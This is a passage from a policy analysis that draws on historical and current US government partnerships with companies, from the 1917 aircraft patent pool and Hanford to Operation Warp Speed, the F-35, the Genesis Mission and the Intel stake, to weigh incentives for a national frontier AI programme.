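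MP stopped all sales to China to comply with the agreements, according to its 2025 results (MP Materials, 2026). Rare-earth concentrate, which MP had mostly sold for refining in China, provided $144 million of its $204 million revenue in 2024. The price floor took effect on 1 October 2025 and brought in $51 million in its first quarter. MP's adjusted EBITDA for that quarter was $39 million, so it would have been negative without the payment.

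The Pentagon may recover some of its costs as a shareholder, as the government may with Intel. It agreed to buy $400 million of the company's preferred stock and received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. The stock and warrant together represented 15% of the company. Kannan and colleagues report that the share price rose from $30 to $63 in two weeks. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Pentagon also committed to up to $350 million of further preferred stock and a $150 million loan.

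Guaranteeing one company a price can make it harder for others to enter the market, though Kannan and colleagues note that MP's competitors publicly supported the deal and asked for more government help. The company, in turn, depends on the government honouring the contract. MP Materials (2025) warned investors that the payments depended on Congress funding them, and that Congress, the courts or the executive branch could find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable". A frontier AI developer that gave up commercial customers for a ten-year government contract would face the same risk.

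### A share of Westinghouse's later profits

Under the Westinghouse agreement, the government's reward depends on the company's future earnings. On 28 October 2025 the US government announced a partnership with Brookfield and Cameco (2025), the owners of the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, to build at least $80 billion of reactors in the United States. The companies presented the reactors partly as a source of power for AI data centres. In their announcement, they mentioned profit-sharing above certain thresholds but gave no figures.

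The government would receive 20% of any cash that Westinghouse distributes beyond the first $17.5 billion, according to Hogan Lovells' *US government announces game changing nuclear partnership with Westinghouse, Brookfield and Cameco*. If distributions reached $20 billion, its share would be $500 million. The government may also require Westinghouse to sell shares to the public if, by 2029, a sale is expected to value the company at $30 billion or more. It could then exchange its share of the distributions for a warrant over 20% of the company's public value above $17.5 billion. At a value of $30 billion, that stake would be worth $2.5 billion before any cost of exercising the warrant.

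The owners would apparently give up nothing unless the government ordered reactors first. World Nuclear News' *Brookfield, Cameco team with US government for AP1000 deployment* describes a condition that the government make a final investment decision and sign definitive agreements to complete at least $80 billion of reactors.

This deal applies the effort condition to the government as well as the company. Officials can speed up permits, arrange finance and promote exports, and the owners cannot easily tell how hard they are trying. Tim Gitzel, Cameco's chief executive, said the government's participation "creates the right incentives" for the government to use all its tools. An AI developer waiting for electricity or export licences might value a similar arrangement. But a government that profits from a company may be tempted to regulate it leniently, which would be a serious problem if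 the government had to decide whether the company's models were safe to release.

The announcement does not yet show that the arrangement works. The parties still had to sign definitive agreements, and Cameco warned of possible litigation, congressional investigations and a ruling that the funding was unlawful. Some of the money was to come from abroad. The deal was part of a $550 billion trade agreement with Japan, whose economic ministry estimated that the United States would use $100 billion of it for the reactors (Pogue, Frank and colleagues, 2025, *U.S. Government and Westinghouse Strike $80bn Nuclear Reactor Deal*).

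### Terms other than money

In the earlier example, the developer needed another $70 million to join. The government could provide some of that value without raising the fee, for instance by letting the company keep its inventions. Federal contractors can usually own the patents on inventions they make with public money, while the government gets a free licence to use them. But patents cover only a small part of what an AI developer owns, because it keeps its weights and training methods mostly as trade secrets, so rights in software and data matter more. Under the usual defence rules, the government gets unlimited rights to software if it paid for all the development, but much narrower rights if the company paid. A developer that brought an existing model into a programme would want the contract to separate that model from anything developed with government money.

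Indemnity, a promise to cover the company's losses if something goes wrong, can also be worth a lot. If the project had a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of damage for which the developer was liable, the expected cost would be $50 million. The developer would then need a fee of at least $200 million to prefer the project to its commercial work, compared with $150 million under a full indemnity. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets agencies indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks. The taxpayer then bears the risk, and the company has less reason to prevent an accident unless the contract makes it pay part of the loss.

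A purchase commitment helps a company that fears nobody will buy what it builds. Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the president offer such commitments, along with loans, loan guarantees and grants, to expand production for national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists these powers and says that certain businesses in Canada, Britain and Australia can also receive help. A programme could use Title III to promise to rent a secure data centre for a set number of years, so the builder would not depend on finding commercial tenants.

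Presidents have interpreted national defence broadly when using this money. On 22 October 2026 President Trump authorised its use for oil exploration, production and refining, in a memorandum that named no projects, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reports that the administration said this would lower fuel prices, but experts were sceptical. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a payment for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that administrations of both parties have used the law to subsidise favoured industries. Such a broad definition would easily cover AI projects, including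 a subsidy to a politically connected developer with a mediocre model.

Title III is also temporary. Congress has renewed parts of the DPA at least 53 times since 1950, but the Congressional Research Service counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. A developer considering a ten-year commitment would want to know what would happen to that commitment if the law lapsed again.

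Antitrust protection is more durable, because section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which provides it, does not expire with most of the Act. Developers that pooled their chips or divided research among themselves might face lawsuits for restricting competition. Section 708 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under those agreements. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The defence might persuade a developer to share information that it would otherwise keep from its rivals. It costs the government almost nothing, though weaker competition could harm customers.

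### Bethlehem Steel and wartime profits

A government and a company can end up in court even when they share the savings. During the First World War, the government's Emergency Fleet Corporation ordered ships from Bethlehem Steel. The contracts paid Bethlehem the cost of the ships, a fixed fee, and half of any saving below an estimated cost. Bethlehem's profits came to about 22% of cost. The government called them excessive and tried to recover some of the money, while Bethlehem sued for bonuses it had not received.

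The government argued that it had agreed under duress, because it needed ships urgently and Bethlehem would not accept other terms. It also argued that the cost estimates had been too high, so Bethlehem collected bonuses for savings that did not come from efficient work. The developer's $233 million saving, which nobody actually made, has the same problem.

In *United States v. Bethlehem Steel Corp.* (1942), the Supreme Court enforced the bargain. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, rejected the idea that a company had overpowered a wartime government, which could have requisitioned the shipyards if it disliked the terms. He left it to Congress to provide any further protection officials needed against war profits. Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented because he thought courts should not enforce a bargain in which one side had exploited the other's desperate need.

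The decision weakens Belfield's suggestion that letting companies profit prevents lengthy lawsuits, because this litigation ended more than 23 years after the armistice. But the lawsuits were over payment for wartime work and began years after the war, so they did not delay the shipbuilding programme. A partnership can therefore lead to a long and expensive lawsuit without delaying urgent work.

About ten weeks after the decision, in April 1942, Congress passed the Renegotiation Act, which let officials review a contractor's profits once they knew the actual costs and recover any part they judged excessive. Congress chose this over a flat 6% limit on profits that the House had approved. A limit based on cost has the same flaw as the 8% fee, since a company at the limit can earn more only by spending more. Several contractors challenged the Act, but the Supreme Court upheld it in *Lichter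 v. United States* (1948), even for contracts signed before the Act if the final payment was still due. The Court reasoned that a Congress that could draft soldiers could also recover excessive profits from the companies supplying them.

Renegotiation can remove the incentive from a profit-sharing contract. Suppose the developer in the example finishes at $900 million and earns its $110 million fee, and officials then decide that $80 million is enough. The company loses its whole reward for saving $100 million, though it would still have been penalised for an overrun. A company that expects this has little reason to cut costs. Congress tried to limit this problem by telling officials to take efficiency and cost reduction into account, but a contractor still could not know in advance how much it would keep.

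Congress let the last general renegotiation law lapse in 1976. To recover part of an AI developer's later profits, the US government would now normally need to agree on a share in the contract, as it did with MP Materials and Westinghouse. Agreeing in advance also gives the company more reason to work hard, because it knows what share it will keep.

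## What did past partnerships achieve, and where did they fail?

Belfield's claim that profit makes companies willing can be tested against the history of American companies' work with their government. They have made aircraft, plutonium, rubber, chips and vaccines under agreements that they were, at least formally, free to refuse. Their rewards ranged from one dollar to tens of billions of dollars, and the results varied almost as widely.

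### The aircraft patent pool of 1917

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, it wanted thousands of aircraft from an industry that had been building a few hundred a year. Officials worried that patents would hinder production. The Wright brothers' patent covered a basic method of keeping an aeroplane balanced in flight, and a judge had given it unusually broad protection in 1913. By 1917 the Wright-Martin company owned the patent and wanted a royalty of 5%.

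In March the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a government body, suggested a patent pool, in which manufacturers would license their patents to one another at set rates. It offered 1.25%, according to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, and the manufacturers resisted. To persuade them, the government could promise larger orders and threaten to condemn the patents, which meant taking them and paying compensation. Congress had already set aside $1 million to buy or condemn them. Wright-Martin and its main rival, Curtiss, agreed in June and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars. Other large companies followed in July.

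The companies ran the pool through a new body, the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, which soon held nearly 200 patents. Members paid $200 for each aircraft they built, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin and $40 to Curtiss until each had received $2 million. *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*, a business history paper, points out that the government got access to all these patents without separate negotiations or long lawsuits for money against it in the Court of Claims. The licence was formally voluntary, but Wright-Martin signed it under threat.

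Historians disagree about whether the aircraft patent pool solved a real problem. The usual account is that patent owners had brought the industry to a standstill and the government had to step in. Katznelson and Howells (2015) argue in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* that officials invented the standstill, and that manufacturers faced no patent barriers in a market where the government was the main buyer. Production, patenting and investment were rising before 1917, according to a summary of their findings in *Patent Wars Sidebar*. In a 2014 piece for Oxford University Press, they add that the Wright side never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing, even after winning its lawsuit. They calculate that the pool cut the Wright royalty to 1%, the same year that Congress considered 5% fair for enemy-owned patents. They suspect that the government abused its power as the dominant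 buyer.

This is good evidence that patents had not stopped production. It is weaker evidence that they did no harm, because manufacturers were expanding in the hope of war orders and might have expanded faster without the threat of royalties. Even with the pool, only about 200 American-built combat planes were at the front when the fighting ended. American factories had built more than 11,000 aircraft during the war, but most were trainers. Inexperienced factories and constant design changes contributed more to the shortage of combat planes than patents did.

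The patent pool mainly benefited the government and manufacturers that had few patents of their own. Critics soon attacked it as an "air trust", but it lasted until 1975, when the Justice Department forced its members to dissolve it for restricting competition.

### Factories that the state owned and companies ran

In the summer of 1940 the US government wanted more aircraft engines, aluminium and explosives than existing factories could supply. Manufacturers did not want to pay for new factories. Aircraft orders had collapsed after the armistice of 1918, and a company that built a huge plant for one war could expect to have little use for it afterwards. Many also waited to see whether Congress would let them deduct the cost of defence plants from their taxable income over five years, which it did that October.

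The Defense Plant Corporation, a government company founded in August 1940, removed the risk for manufacturers by owning the factories. A manufacturer usually designed a plant to suit its own methods, built it with public money and leased it, often for a dollar a year if the government was buying the output. Most leases included an option to buy the plant after the war. The corporation spent roughly $7 billion on more than 2,000 projects. Gerald White's history, *Billions for Defense* (1980), records that by 1945 the corporation owned about 90% of the country's magnesium capacity, about 70% of its aircraft and aircraft engine capacity, and more than half of its aluminium capacity.

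American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and more than 96,000 in 1944. Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan, which the federal Defense Plant Corporation owned, started so badly that people called it "Will It Run", but by 1944 it was finishing a heavy bomber about every hour. Alexander Field (2022), in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War*, argues that manufacturing productivity nevertheless fell during the war as factories switched to unfamiliar products and ran short of materials. On this view, the government got its aircraft by paying for a vast amount of labour and machinery, and the companies' skill mattered less than their reputation suggests.

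After the Second World War, the companies that had run the government's plants were in a strong position to buy them, because few others could use them. U.S. Steel paid $47.5 million for a steelworks in Utah that had cost the government about $200 million. But owning the plants also let the government choose who got them. Alcoa had been the only American producer of new aluminium before the war and had run most of the government's aluminium plants during it. The government passed many of those plants to Reynolds and Kaiser, which ended Alcoa's monopoly. A state that owned the data centres in a national AI programme could likewise decide which developers used them afterwards.

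### DuPont and the plutonium works

By the autumn of 1942 the Manhattan Project needed a company to produce plutonium, which scientists had so far made only in tiny amounts. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, told the chemical company DuPont that no other firm could do the job, according to *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records*, the Hagley archive's guide to its papers on the project.

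DuPont's directors had several reasons to refuse the project. The Nuclear Museum quotes Walter Carpenter, the company's president, as later saying it was "about equivalent to perpetual motion". An accident might devastate the surrounding area. The directors also remembered the backlash after DuPont sold gunpowder to the Allies at a large profit in the First World War. Critics called the company a "merchant of death", and in the 1930s senators questioned its owners in public hearings on the arms trade.

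Groves won the directors over by appealing to patriotism and telling them that the president wanted the project to go ahead. Crawford Greenewalt, a DuPont engineer who later ran the company, said that it then became "a question of patriotic duty", according to the Nuclear Museum. The contract covered DuPont's costs and paid a fixed fee of one dollar, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. The government would own any patents and cover any losses or liabilities. Carpenter also said that DuPont did not want to stay in the atomic weapons business after the war.

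The government's promise to cover liabilities was very valuable to DuPont because its workers might fall ill years later, as had women who painted watch dials with luminous radium paint during the First World War. Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*, which reproduces passages from Groves's memoir, describes how the government accepted responsibility for the unusual hazards and set up a special fund for claims. President Roosevelt initialled a letter confirming the arrangement, and DuPont kept a copy. According to the same memoir, the government paid DuPont's full one-dollar fee soon after Japan's defeat, before the contract had run its term, so auditors objected and DuPont had to return 33 cents.

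DuPont's first reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, started up in September 1944, less than two years after the company agreed to take part. Hanford supplied the plutonium for the first nuclear test and for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Time's *How to Make a Buck* put the cost of the plant at $350 million.

Hanford offers one example of what a company does when nobody can specify the work in advance. Physicists designed the reactor with about 1,500 channels for uranium fuel, but DuPont's engineers insisted on room for about 500 more, which some of the physicists thought a waste of time. Within hours of reaching significant power, the reactor began to shut itself down because it was producing a form of xenon that absorbed the neutrons it needed. Loading fuel into the spare channels solved the problem. DuPont had no prospect of profit from doing more than the design required, but the extra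 channels also cost it nothing because the government was paying.

The government kept the plant, the plutonium and the patents, and DuPont left as soon as it could. Carpenter recalled in *Walter S. Carpenter's Interview* (Voices of the Manhattan Project) that General Electric was "very anxious" to take over Hanford. In 1950 the government asked DuPont to build and run another plant, this time for hydrogen bomb materials. Time reported that Greenewalt, by then DuPont's president, said the company had not wanted the job and had accepted it only after the government's highest officials called it vital. DuPont ran the plant, at Savannah River in South Carolina, for its costs plus a dollar a year until 1989, according to the American Institute of Physics.

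Profit alone does not explain why DuPont took on the project. A larger fee might even have made the offer worse, because it would have revived the accusation of profiteering. But the company insisted that the project must not cost it money, and it would probably have refused if the government had left it liable for an accident. Under the participation condition, a company can accept a fee of almost nothing if it values the project for other reasons and the contract removes its losses.

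### Synthetic rubber, 1942 to 1955

Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut the United States off from about 90% of its natural rubber. Every tank, aircraft and lorry needed rubber, and the country's stocks would last about a year at the peacetime rate of use. American companies knew how to make synthetic rubber but had produced only a few thousand tons of it in 1941. Natural rubber was normally cheaper, so a private synthetic plant could expect to lose its customers after the war. Standard Oil of New Jersey and the tyre companies had been quarrelling over patents, some of which Standard had acquired from the German company IG Farben.

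The government dealt with both problems. In December 1941, Standard and the four largest tyre makers agreed to share patents and technical information. The next March, when it settled an antitrust case, Standard agreed to allow royalty-free use of key patents during the war. The Defense Plant Corporation then paid about $700 million for some 50 plants, which oil, chemical and tyre companies ran in return for their costs and a management fee.

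Officials also paid for more than one way to make butadiene, the main ingredient in synthetic rubber. Oil companies favoured petroleum, while senators from farm states demanded that the programme use alcohol made from grain. Alcohol cost more than petroleum, but the alcohol plants started sooner and supplied most of the butadiene in 1943 and 1944. Synthetic rubber output exceeded 800,000 tons in 1945, more rubber than the country had used in a normal year before the war.

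The programme was much less impressive as research. Companies and universities shared their results under government contracts from 1942 onwards, but Peter Morris, in *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program* (1989), found that this produced few major innovations. Companies had little reason to put their best ideas into a programme that would share them with competitors. At about the time the government sold the plants, Goodrich and Firestone each announced that it had made a near-copy of natural rubber outside the shared programme. Sharing patents helped companies copy a known process quickly but weakened their reasons to look for a new one, and a frontier AI programme would need companies to do both.

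The government sold nearly all the plants in 1955, for somewhat less than $300 million. Most went to companies that had been running them or to others in the same industries. The buyers acquired a working industry and many trained staff, after taxpayers had paid for the years when nobody knew whether the business would survive. The attorney general had to approve the sales, to prevent a few buyers from ending up with the whole market.

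### SEMATECH

SEMATECH was a peacetime partnership. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in making memory chips, and the Pentagon feared that its weapons would come to depend on foreign suppliers. In 1987, 14 American chipmakers formed a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The federal government contributed about $100 million a year and the members matched it, each paying 1% of its chip sales up to $15 million.

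SEMATECH's members were competitors and did not want to show one another how they made their chips. The consortium first planned to develop manufacturing processes that all of them could use, but it soon shifted most of its effort to working with their equipment suppliers. Every member wanted better machines and could get them without revealing its own processes. Smaller chipmakers outside the consortium objected that public money was helping their largest rivals.

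American chipmakers regained the largest share of the world market in 1993. It is hard to know how much the SEMATECH consortium contributed, because Japan was in recession, a trade agreement had opened part of the Japanese market, and Intel was selling many microprocessors. One of the consortium's failures was its attempt to rescue GCA, an American maker of the machines that print circuits on chips. It spent heavily, but GCA closed in 1993.

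In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared Sematech members' research spending with that of other American chipmakers before and after 1987, allowing for lasting differences between the companies. Membership reduced a company's spending by about 9%, or roughly $300 million a year for the group. Irwin and Klenow think the most likely explanation is that members stopped duplicating one another's work, so they learned as much for less money. The reduction would be a bad result, though, if the government wanted more research.

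If they are right, the members kept much of the gain and would have profited from the consortium even if they had paid for all of it, so they did not need the subsidy. SEMATECH's own behaviour supports this, since its board decided in 1994 to stop taking federal money after 1996 and the consortium carried on without it. The subsidy may still have helped to bring suspicious rivals together, but the spending figures do not measure that effect. Frontier AI developers might save even more by sharing safety tests or security research, since each now pays for its own.

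### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to deliver 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Vaccines normally take years to develop. A company that built a production line before its trials finished would lose what it had spent on the line if the vaccine failed, and earlier epidemics had sometimes ended before a vaccine was ready to sell.

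The government took over much of this risk, on different terms for different companies. It paid Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, about $955 million for development and then $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Pfizer refused development money because it wanted to avoid official supervision. In July 2020 it agreed to sell the government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, to be paid only if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Federal law also protected all the manufacturers from most lawsuits over injuries.

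These agreements relied on compulsion further down the supply chain. Officials used priority orders under the Defense Production Act to get vaccine makers glass vials, filters and factory time. Pfizer got similar help when it sold the government a second 100 million doses in December 2020. The priority given to vaccines also affected patients who needed other drugs. That month Horizon Therapeutics announced a shortage of its drug for thyroid eye disease, because vaccine orders had displaced it at a contractor's factory.

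Regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. By the end of January the two companies had released about 64 million doses, roughly a third of what they were due to deliver by the end of March, according to a Government Accountability Office audit. The total passed 300 million before the middle of the year. Administering the vaccine went worse at first. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December but vaccinated only about three million.

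Some of the investments failed. The government had ordered 100 million doses from Novavax, whose vaccine did not get American authorisation until July 2022. A Baltimore factory run by Emergent BioSolutions contaminated Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and congressional investigators later found that nearly 400 million doses were wasted because of quality problems. The programme survived these failures because it had backed six vaccines and needed only one or two to work.

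The public gained far more than it paid, in lives and in an earlier return to work. Pfizer's vaccine brought in almost $37 billion in 2021, and Moderna made a profit of $12 billion that year. The contracts gave the government no share of these profits. Operation Warp Speed is the strongest case for Belfield's argument, because the companies stood to make large profits and worked very fast. But they also had an emergency, a guaranteed buyer and the chance to end a pandemic, so nobody can say how much of their speed was due to the profits.

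### The F-35

Belfield prefers the F-35 fighter to any of these as the main model for an allied AI project. The United States developed the F-35 with several allies and with Lockheed Martin as the lead contractor. Belfield concedes that the programme is notorious for overruns.

The Pentagon wanted a relatively affordable aircraft in three similar versions, for the Air Force, the Navy and the Marine Corps. Companies needed little persuading to take part. Boeing and Lockheed each built a prototype, and Lockheed won the contract in 2001. Lockheed's position then caused trouble, because the services had no other new fighter of this kind to buy.

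Allies joined the F-35 programme to share the development cost and to get work for their industries. Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024) describes three levels of membership. Britain, the only member of the top level, contributed $2 billion, or about 8% of the estimated cost of the main development phase. Italy gave $1 billion and the Netherlands $800 million, while Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey gave between $125 million and $175 million each. A larger contribution bought more influence over the design and more access to the technology. Together the allies pledged about $4.5 billion, less than a fifth of the estimated cost of that phase. Their companies had to compete for work, with no guaranteed share.

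Even an allied member could lose its place. The United States removed Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system, and the engine work planned for Turkey went to Norway and the Netherlands.

Belfield mistakenly gives the programme's initial research and development cost as $400 billion. The table shows the Pentagon's estimates, not adjusted for inflation. The first three rows come from *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. The last row combines figures from Breaking Defense's *F-35 lifetime price tag dips beneath $2 trillion* (2026) and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Price Rising due to New Upgrades, Inflation, More*.

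| Year of estimate | Development ($ billion) | Development, purchase and construction ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 34.4 | 233.0 |
| 2012 | 55.2 | 395.7 |
| 2023 | 87.4 | 485.2 |
| 2025 | 106.6 | 536.3 |

The $400 billion figure is close to the 2012 estimate for developing and buying the whole American fleet. The initial estimate for development alone was less than a tenth of that. The error matters because Belfield compares the $400 billion with the cost of a data centre for a very large training run. The United States and its allies agreed to share a research bill much smaller than $400 billion, and the Pentagon then spread the cost of buying the aircraft over decades.

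Running the fleet will cost more than buying it. The Pentagon now expects to spend about $1.93 trillion over the programme's life, down from its previous estimate of $2.06 trillion, but Breaking Defense notes that the new figure also assumes the Air Force's version will retire five years earlier.

The aircraft also arrive late. GAO found that all 110 aircraft Lockheed delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days the year before. The main cause was a delayed package of computer upgrades. From July 2024 the Pentagon accepted aircraft that could not fight, used them for training, and held back about $5 million on each. The engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, also delivered all 123 of its engines late.

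Both companies were earning incentive fees at the time. One Lockheed contract paid part of the fee for on-time delivery even if an aircraft was up to 60 days late. When officials realised that Lockheed would miss most of the fee on a later contract, they redirected more than $200 million of that fee to improving Lockheed's software laboratories and fixing problems with the upgrades. Pratt & Whitney lost more than $10 million in penalties for lateness but earned tens of millions for passing quality tests and assembling engines quickly. The incentive formula can reward effort only if the buyer sets demanding targets and withholds the fee when the company misses them.

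Maintenance contracts had the same weakness. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of time that American F-35s could perform all their missions fell from 38% to 25%, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). From 2020 to 2023, the programme office still paid Lockheed more than $114 million in fees meant to improve readiness and the supply of parts. The targets were lower than the armed services' requirements, and officials and the company could adjust the measured results for problems outside Lockheed's control, such as maintenance the services had put off. These adjustments were often reasonable, but they raised the fees for full readiness from an estimated $30 million to more than $55 million. The DoD Inspector General (2025) criticised a later contract, on which the Pentagon had paid Lockheed $1.7 billion by July 2025 although the fleet did not meet the services' minimum standards.

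Officials told GAO that they had trouble setting higher targets because Lockheed has a lot of leverage in negotiations. Part of that leverage comes from the Pentagon's failure to secure all the designs and instructions it would need to maintain the aircraft itself. Buying them later has proved slow and expensive. Military mechanics cannot repair some corrosion without the contractor's help. An AI programme could end up in the same position if it paid for a model but did not obtain the weights.

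The F-35 programme has given Lockheed a customer that cannot easily leave. It has also given work to about 1,650 American suppliers in 47 states, which makes it hard for Congress to cut. The armed forces got an advanced aircraft. More than 1,200 are flying in 20 countries, and foreign governments keep ordering them. The programme has failed more on cost, punctuality and upkeep than on invention. Lockheed was willing throughout, so a company's willingness is not enough to make a partnership succeed.

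### Demand, risk and profit

In the programmes that worked best, officials could check the result without relying on the company, for example whether a reactor produced plutonium or a vaccine passed a trial. Officials also avoided depending on a single approach. They paid for butadiene from both oil and alcohol, and the Manhattan Project pursued uranium and plutonium bombs at the same time. On the F-35, the Pentagon chose one design from one company and began production long before testing had finished, so it had to pay to fix faults in aircraft it had already bought.

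Risk was at least as important to the companies as profit. In the Second World War and in 2020, they hesitated mainly because they might build something nobody would buy, or might have to pay for an accident. The government persuaded them by owning the factory, guaranteeing a purchase or accepting the liability. It could then pay them a modest fee, and it paid DuPont almost nothing.

War also reduced what companies could earn from other work. American carmakers were reluctant to convert their factories to weapons production in 1941, when car sales were booming. In February 1942 the government halted the production of civilian cars, and the same companies converted within months. Pearl Harbor had made their managers and workers more patriotic, but without war work their factories would now have stood idle. The government could also seize the plant of a company that refused an order. Wartime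 cooperation is therefore poor evidence that companies will join freely in peacetime, whatever share of the profits they get.

Profit explains more of a company's decision to take part when the company has other customers. General Electric wanted Hanford partly because it hoped to build a business in nuclear power, and SEMATECH's members stayed because they saved money. Frontier AI developers are in much the same position as carmakers in 1941, since their commercial market is booming and no war has shut it down. Reducing their risks, as the government did for DuPont, would probably not be enough to win them over.

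## What partnerships with AI companies exist or are proposed?

Most of the leading American frontier AI developers have agreed to work with their government, even though they have plenty of commercial customers. The agreements signed so far have required little of them, but some current proposals would require much more.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump's AI programme for science, the Genesis Mission, is the closest thing the United States has to a civilian national AI programme. By 18 December 2025, less than a month after Trump's order created it, 24 organisations had signed memorandums of understanding with the Energy Department. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with chipmakers such as Nvidia and cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services. Meta is not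 on the list. All 24 had shown interest before anyone asked them to sign, either by answering a public request for information or through related projects they already had with the department.

A memorandum of understanding normally records an intention to cooperate and does not oblige either side to spend money, so a company can withdraw with almost no penalty. OpenAI said it wanted to work more closely with the national laboratories and have more researchers use its models, according to FedScoop. Those researchers may become paying customers, and the laboratories have scientific data that AI developers lack.

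Companies that accept Department of Energy funding take on obligations, which the department sets out in a set of model contracts, *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (July 2026). In the main version, the department pays a fixed amount each time it accepts a completed milestone, and it reviews after six months whether the project should continue. Some companies must also contribute their own money or work.

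The patent terms are mostly standard for federal contracts, but the government's free licence expressly covers developing and distributing scientific AI models. The government also has "march-in rights", which let it make the company license an invention to others if, for example, the company fails to bring it into use. Critics object that under such terms the public pays for research while private owners collect the profits. March-in rights do little to answer this objection, because no agency used them in the four decades after Congress created them in 1980. Data rights matter more to a frontier developer. A separate appendix covers them in an "open" and a "proprietary" version, and the choice between the two may decide who benefits most.

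Other terms might put off a frontier developer. The company must promise that, to the best of its knowledge, the data and AI systems it supplies do not infringe anyone's intellectual property. That promise would be risky for the several developers that have faced copyright lawsuits over their training data. The company must also cover the government's liability for claims arising from the project, unless the government was at fault, whereas at Hanford the government covered DuPont's liability.

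Either side can end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. If the department ends it, its own contracting officer decides whether the company gets anything for a half-finished milestone, and the company cannot claim lost profits. A company can therefore join with little risk of being locked in, but it would be unwise to build a data centre on the strength of such a contract. MP Materials, by contrast, built its magnet business around a ten-year guarantee.

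The programme's budget is also small by the industry's standards. The order provides no money and depends on what Congress appropriates, according to the Federal Register text. A 2025 budget law gave the department $150 million for scientific AI models, and the call for proposals that uses these contracts offered about $293 million. Genesis shows that developers will join a national programme when joining requires little of them and they can easily leave, but not whether they would give up commercial work for one.

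### The Pentagon's agreements of 2025

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to build prototypes for military and administrative work, including AI agents that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Pentagon committed only about $2 million when it announced OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI's revenue was then about $10 billion a year, so even the full $200 million would have equalled about 2% of a year's revenue.

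The companies had more to gain from later business. Federal law lets an agency follow a successful prototype with a production contract without holding a new competition, if it chose the developer competitively. The developers were also competing for business from civilian agencies, and in August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered the government a year's use of their chatbots for a dollar. Unlike DuPont, which had also charged a dollar, they wanted the government as a long-term customer.

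OpenAI's agreement was due to end in July 2026 and Anthropic's had a two-year term, so a dissatisfied developer could decline to renew when its agreement ended. But a short contract does not limit what a powerful customer can do to a company that disagrees with it, and Anthropic's agreement broke down early because of a dispute over how the Pentagon could use its models.

### The government's shares in Intel

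In August 2025 Intel gave the US government 433 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants that the government had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. The government paid $20.47 a share when the market price was nearly $25. In return, it dropped some conditions on Intel's grants, including a duty to share certain profits.

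The government did not take a seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% of the company, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. The warrant discourages Intel from selling the factories, which gives the government some influence over the company's strategy.

By the earlier definition, Intel's deal looks much more like participation under threat than a free bargain. On 7 August Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. Fifteen days later Intel announced the deal. Trump said afterwards that Tan had walked in wanting to keep his job and had ended up giving the country $10 billion. Intel also needed the grants and might have lost them if it had refused.

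Intel warned investors that the deal might lead to lawsuits. The CHIPS Act authorises financial assistance but does not expressly mention buying shares. A shareholder could also object that Intel gave away a tenth of the company for money it already expected. Intel could reply that most of the money had depended on reaching construction targets, and that the deal provided the cash sooner and with fewer conditions. A company also cannot easily undo such a deal, because it cannot force the government to sell the shares.

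The government's stake in Intel has done very well so far. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, though other chip stocks had also risen sharply. At that price the full stake would be worth more than $40 billion. A stake can address the complaint that public money funds private gain far better than a patent licence does, because it gives taxpayers a share of the profits. The vaccine contracts of 2020 gave them no comparable share.

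When the government's deal with Intel was announced, Scott Lincicome, a trade specialist at the Cato Institute, objected that politics would increasingly drive Intel's decisions. He also feared that other companies might feel pressure to buy Intel's products and that its competitors would suffer. The following month Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel. Nvidia needs the government's permission to sell advanced chips to China, but its chief executive said the administration had played no part in the decision. He may well have been right, since the two companies also planned to design products together. But outsiders cannot easily tell a commercial decision from a political favour when the government owns part of one company and regulates the other.

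### Would AI developers give the public a share?

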